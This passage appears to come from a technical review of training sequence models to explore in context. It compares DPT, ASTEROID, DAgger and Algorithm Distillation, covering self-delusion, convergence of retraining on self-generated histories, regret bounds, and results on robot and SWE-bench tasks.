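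It's less clear which problem the mixture solved, because the fixed policy had access to the optimal action. At step $t$ it took that action with probability $1-2/\sqrt t$ (never in the first four steps) and otherwise took a perturbed version of it. By step 100 the probability had reached 80 per cent. In the bandit, a perturbation moved the choice by one or two arms, so a first pull of arm 10 in the training data means that the best arm is 8, 9, 11 or 12. A model trained only on these histories can learn that rule and then fall into self-delusion by applying it to its own first pull, which it chose with no information about the best arm.

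The stock-ordering task supports the same conclusion. A shop decides how much to order and then observes the full demand, whatever it ordered, so the model's orders don't affect the demand figures in its history. In the fixed data, the recorded orders cluster around the right quantity, so a model can rely on them and neglect the demand figures. The gain from mixing must come from a change in how the model uses its recorded orders, and a leak of the answer explains that change at least as well as compounding error does. Self-generated histories can fix both problems, as Douglas and colleagues' padlock experiment showed for delusion.

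Final performance was about the same when the fixed policy was UCB, which doesn't know the best arm. But that run also included self-generated histories, so it doesn't show how much they add when the fixed data don't reveal the best arm.

### Whether such training settles down

When a model trains on its own histories, learning changes the histories it generates next, and a different model may then fit them better. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that affect the data used to test them. Repeated retraining can oscillate forever. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work proved that it converges under strong conditions, such as a smooth and strongly convex loss, which transformers don't meet.

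Retraining a model on histories it generated can fail to converge. Suppose there are two kinds of history, A and B, with right answers 0 and 1, and a model must give the same answer $\theta$ to both. Suppose its answer also affects which histories it sees, so that it ends up in B with probability $1-\theta$. Under squared error, the best answer for the data it generates is then $1-\theta$. If the model starts at 0.9 and is retrained each time on only its latest data, its answer moves to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and keeps alternating.

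DAgger keeps all earlier data, which ends the swing. The third model trains on both previous batches and reaches 0.5, and later models stay there. Making a third of the data a fixed set, half from A and half from B, also helps, because each swing is then two-thirds as large as the last. So the pool of old histories can stabilise training as well as save computing time.

A model that can distinguish A from B avoids this problem because it outputs 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which is correct however often each occurs. Wang and colleagues make the same argument for a transformer that can represent the ideal predictor and has unlimited data, and they saw no instability in their experiments. The argument is weaker for a model whose context drops old transitions, because the model may be unable to distinguish histories that call for different actions.

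### A learner without mismatch that still explores too little

Learning the ideal predictor does not always lead to good actions. Under squared loss, the shop in Wang and colleagues' pricing example keeps charging 1.5 and never finds out which market it is in. The learner already makes the best possible prediction on the histories it generates, so mismatch is not the cause, and training on more of those histories would only add examples of the same uninformative action.

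For a problem with $k$ possible tasks, Wang and colleagues bound the regret, up to constants and logarithms of $T$, by

$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T+\frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ is the most reward per step that the trained model loses compared with the ideal predictor. $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the least information that any of its actions provides for telling the true task from another. For the shop, the ideal predictor has $\Delta_{\text{explore}}=0$, so the bound is infinite. Small random deviations make the bound finite but increase its first term. When only four tasks were possible, the trained transformer lost less reward than exact posterior averaging in a linear bandit. It also beat exact posterior sampling in a 20-armed bandit, where sampling explored more than necessary. Fitting the ideal predictor more closely therefore does not always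 improve performance.

*OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, applies this kind of training to more business problems, including queue control and the sale of limited capacity, where past actions also affect the current state. It describes generating the training histories with a rule fixed in advance, and recommends that they resemble the ones the model will meet in use. The model had lower regret than the standard algorithms in all four kinds of task tested. In stock ordering, a model trained on 100-step histories also ran for 200 steps, with only the last 100 as input, and its orders stayed close to optimal. This test included a version in which the shop can't see demand beyond its stock and so has to explore.

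### Learning to search from an expert who never searches

Exploration is harder to teach when each attempt takes many steps. Poddar and colleagues propose a method for this case, ASTEROID, in which the student's own episodes serve only as context and the expert supplies a complete episode to imitate. The basic version is for tasks where the hidden fact stays fixed over several episodes:

1. Train the student on expert episodes with no context. It learns to head for a goal picked at random.
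2. In round $k$, draw a task and let the current student play $k$ episodes.
3. Let the expert, which knows the goal, play one more episode of the same task.
4. Add this example to the data, and train the student to predict each expert action from its own $k$ episodes and the expert's episode so far. Then start round $k+1$.

Their example has three doors, one of which pays a reward. After step 1, the student picks a door at random in every episode and is right a third of the time. In round 1, it may try door A and find no reward. The expert then goes to B in half of these tasks and to C in the other half, so the student learns to try B or C. In round 2, its context may contain failures at both A and B, in which case the expert always goes to C. After training, the student succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third, although the expert never opened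 a wrong door.

The labels have the right proportions because the student's context is compliant, meaning that its actions reflect no hidden knowledge. If $z$ is the hidden fact, $h$ the context and $o$ the current observation, the expert's action has the distribution

$$P(a^*\mid h,o)=\sum_z \pi^*(a^*\mid o,z)\,P(z\mid h),$$

which is posterior sampling. DPT's labels have the same property. DPT, however, trains on random histories, and in a large room a random walk rarely reaches any door. ASTEROID's students walk to doors from the start, so their histories contain the successes and failures that a searcher has to learn from.

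The context grows by one episode per round because a student that has trained on three episodes of context and then plays ten will forget its early failures and repeat them, which fills the data with searches that a fully trained student wouldn't make. In a test on a robot task, a growing context led to faster learning than a range of lengths fixed from the start.

### Why labels at every step did worse than cloning

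Poddar and colleagues also tried standard DAgger, in which an expert labels each step of the student's own trajectory. It did worse than behaviour cloning in the robot tasks.

Suppose there are two doors, one ten steps to the left of the start and one ten steps to the right, and only the expert knows which is correct. A cloned student picks its first direction at random. From then on, its own steps look like those of an expert heading for that door, so it keeps going and arrives after ten steps. Under DAgger, the expert labels each step of the student's own walk with the direction of the correct door. Until the student reaches a door, its walk holds no information about which one is correct, so at every point half the labels are left and half are right. A student that fits these labels perfectly picks a new random direction at every step and takes 100 steps on average to reach a door.

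DAgger removes the self-delusion here, but the search gets worse. The student correctly learns that its own steps are no evidence about the door, but without the delusion, nothing makes it continue to the door it set out for. ASTEROID keeps the delusion within an episode, where it is useful. The student has trained on steps that an informed expert took, so in use it treats its own steps as informed and continues to the door. When the episode ends, those steps join the context, which the student has been trained to treat as the steps of an uninformed searcher. DPT's proof of posterior sampling relies on the same reset between episodes.

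The difficulty disappears when one action is a complete attempt, which is why Wang and colleagues could label every pull in a bandit. It also disappears when the expert knows no more than the student.

### What the proofs establish

Poddar and colleagues analyse whole episodes. The student commits to a guess about the hidden fact at the start of each episode. The quantity $e_k$ is the total variation distance between the student's distribution over guesses and that of posterior sampling, averaged over the student's own contexts at episode $k$.

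Their first theorem is that the student matches posterior sampling exactly on the histories it visits. The result requires contexts to be compliant, which is automatic for a student that never receives the hidden fact. It also requires that the data cover the current student's histories, that the network can represent posterior sampling, and that every round of training finds the exact optimum. The proof is by induction over rounds. If the student is exact for contexts of $k-1$ episodes, its next episode has the right distribution, so the new data are right for contexts of $k$ episodes.

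The comparison with offline training drops the last two assumptions. Take an offline student with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on contexts from posterior sampling, the most favourable source. The argument behind the quadratic bound, with episodes in place of steps, gives

$$e_k\le \varepsilon+(k-1)\varepsilon=k\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\le\frac{\varepsilon K(K+1)}{2}.$$

If a student is trained on its own histories, the no-regret argument shows that the sum is at most $\varepsilon K$, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $\varepsilon$ now includes the regret of training. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 40 episodes, this bound is 0.4, compared with 8.2 for a student that wasn't trained on its own histories.

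Poddar and colleagues write that an offline learner can incur error of order $\varepsilon K^2$, but the proof gives only an upper bound and includes no task in which an offline learner reaches it. The linear guarantee applies to the best student produced during training, while the method returns the last one. The $\varepsilon$ in this guarantee is again different from the offline learner's.

To turn these errors into lost reward, the proof assumes that a wrong guess affects only the episode in which it occurs. This isn't strictly true in the three-door example, where a student that tries A twice lowers its chance of success in the third episode from 1 to 1/2. But a wasted attempt in that example reduces the reward over the whole run by at most one episode's worth, so the total still holds.

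### Results in eleven environments

The tests include grid rooms, a four-legged robot looking for a goal, mazes that show only the nearest squares, household object search, and robot arms that work by touch or with a camera on the wrist. Under a fixed exploration budget, Poddar and colleagues report returns about twice those of the other methods. DPT hardly ever succeeded with the four-legged robot. ASTEROID succeeded about 92 per cent of the time at finding and lifting a cube with a simulated arm, using only touch and the arm's last action, while cloning succeeded about 48 per cent of the time. On a real arm with its cameras off, ASTEROID's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than cloning's, but over ten trials that is a difference of four grasps.

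Most of these tasks last a single episode, so the student acts up to a random point and the expert takes over from there. The proofs don't cover this version of the method. It also has no boundary between episodes to signal when the student should stop relying on its earlier steps, so delusion could last longer.

The offline methods received as much data as ASTEROID used in all its rounds. For the 10 by 10 Dark Room this was 10,000 histories, a tenth of what Lee and colleagues originally gave DPT. The comparison is fair for a given amount of data, but it reveals little about how DPT performs with ample data. It also does not isolate the effect of matching the training histories to those the student generates in use, because ASTEROID's histories are also far more informative than random ones. Training on a fixed set of histories from the cloned student, which also walks to goals, would help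 to separate the effect of matching from that of more informative histories.

### Software agents with a stronger teacher

Li and colleagues applied DAgger to language models that fix software bugs. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. Unlike ASTEROID's expert, the teacher received only the history the student had, so hidden knowledge could not make its labels at each turn point to different goals.

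In the main version, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn, including those where the student acts. In another version, the student begins and the teacher finishes, as in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment. The trained students in the table all used the same collection of practice problems, except the one trained with reinforcement learning, which used a subset of 293. The scores are for 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

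| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on own runs | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Own runs, with the teacher's probabilities as targets | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

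The smaller student solved about 20 more problems when trained on the turn-by-turn mixture than when trained on teacher runs. When trained entirely on its own runs, it gained only two or three. Li and colleagues attribute this small gain to a cold start, in which a weak student soon gets stuck and the teacher then labels histories that don't lead to a solution. The training loss also differed between these methods, so the choice of histories may not account for the whole gap.

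They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the smaller student's word probabilities and the teacher's on the student's own histories. When the student trained only on teacher runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With either mixture it stayed near 0.10. The rise fits a growing mismatch, but overfitting to the teacher's runs could also cause it. Measuring the divergence on fresh teacher runs would help tell these apart, because overfitting should raise it there as well.

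### Reinforcement learning on the model's own rollouts

RL² doesn't need an expert's answers. It uses reinforcement learning to train a network to maximize total reward over several episodes of the same task, and the network generates every training history itself. The histories it trains on therefore match those it generates when used, apart from the small lag between collecting a batch and updating the weights. The network can also learn to explore, because the training objective includes the reward that exploration leads to in later episodes.

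Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, because the reward shows whether a run went well but not which action was right. Poddar and colleagues found that it produced good searches in a 5 by 5 Dark Room but fell far behind ASTEROID in larger and more physical tasks. When an arm had to find a peg with its wrist camera and insert it, reinforcement learning succeeded only 10 per cent of the time after 100 million steps over about four days, compared with about 78 per cent for ASTEROID.

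They report that ASTEROID needs up to 100 times less interaction than reinforcement learning. For the touch-based task, their run counts imply at most 6 million steps for ASTEROID against 100 million for reinforcement learning, a factor of at least about 17. These counts exclude training the expert, which took about eight hours of reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the scene. That is still quick, because a task is much easier to learn when nothing is hidden.

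Supervised methods also have a limit that reinforcement learning lacks. As Poddar and colleagues acknowledge, a student can't learn to gather information through behaviour that the expert never shows. Suppose a sign on a side wall names the correct door. An expert who already knows the door never walks to the sign, so no label directs the student there, and the student keeps trying doors. A network trained on reward could find the sign, given enough experience. Poddar and colleagues also note that posterior sampling isn't the most efficient way to explore.

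### The missing answer for Algorithm Distillation

These remedies are harder to apply to AD, because its target is the source algorithm's next action. Some source algorithms can still supply that target for histories the model generated. UCB, for example, is a formula that works on any record of pulls and rewards. Wang and colleagues allow for targets of this kind, which apply an algorithm to a given history without knowledge of the task. One could therefore run an AD model on a bandit, compute UCB's choice at every step, and train the model on those choices.

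A source such as A3C or DQN has no such formula. Its next action depends on its network's weights, which were shaped by its own experience. Suppose that in ten episodes of Dark Room the learner has searched the left half and found nothing, while the source, at the same stage of its run, has searched the right half. The source's saved network may well choose to go left next, which makes sense given the source's experience but sends the learner back over empty squares. That choice also reflects information missing from the learner's history, so it can create the conditions for self-delusion. Keeping the action from the original record instead would repeat the mistake of scheduled sampling.

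The faithful answer is the action the source algorithm would take if the learner's history had been its own. Finding it would require starting a new copy of the source and updating it on the learner's transitions in order. This is possible in principle for DQN, which can learn from transitions that another policy collected. A3C's updates are designed for actions chosen by its current policy, so the result would no longer be A3C as it normally runs. With either algorithm, every self-generated history needs its own training run, and each new version of the learner produces new histories. The procedure would therefore need a new batch of source runs in every round, whereas Laskin and colleagues needed their 2,000 source runs for the grid tasks only once.

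An easier choice is to use the optimal action as the target, but that turns AD into a form of DPT and gives up AD's main convenience, which is not needing to know the optimal action.

The obstacle may matter less than it seems. If the source algorithm chooses actions using only its recorded history, a learner that copied it perfectly would generate histories with the same distribution as its training data, so there would be no mismatch to remove. In the grid tasks, Algorithm Distillation (AD) matched RL² without training on any histories it had generated itself.
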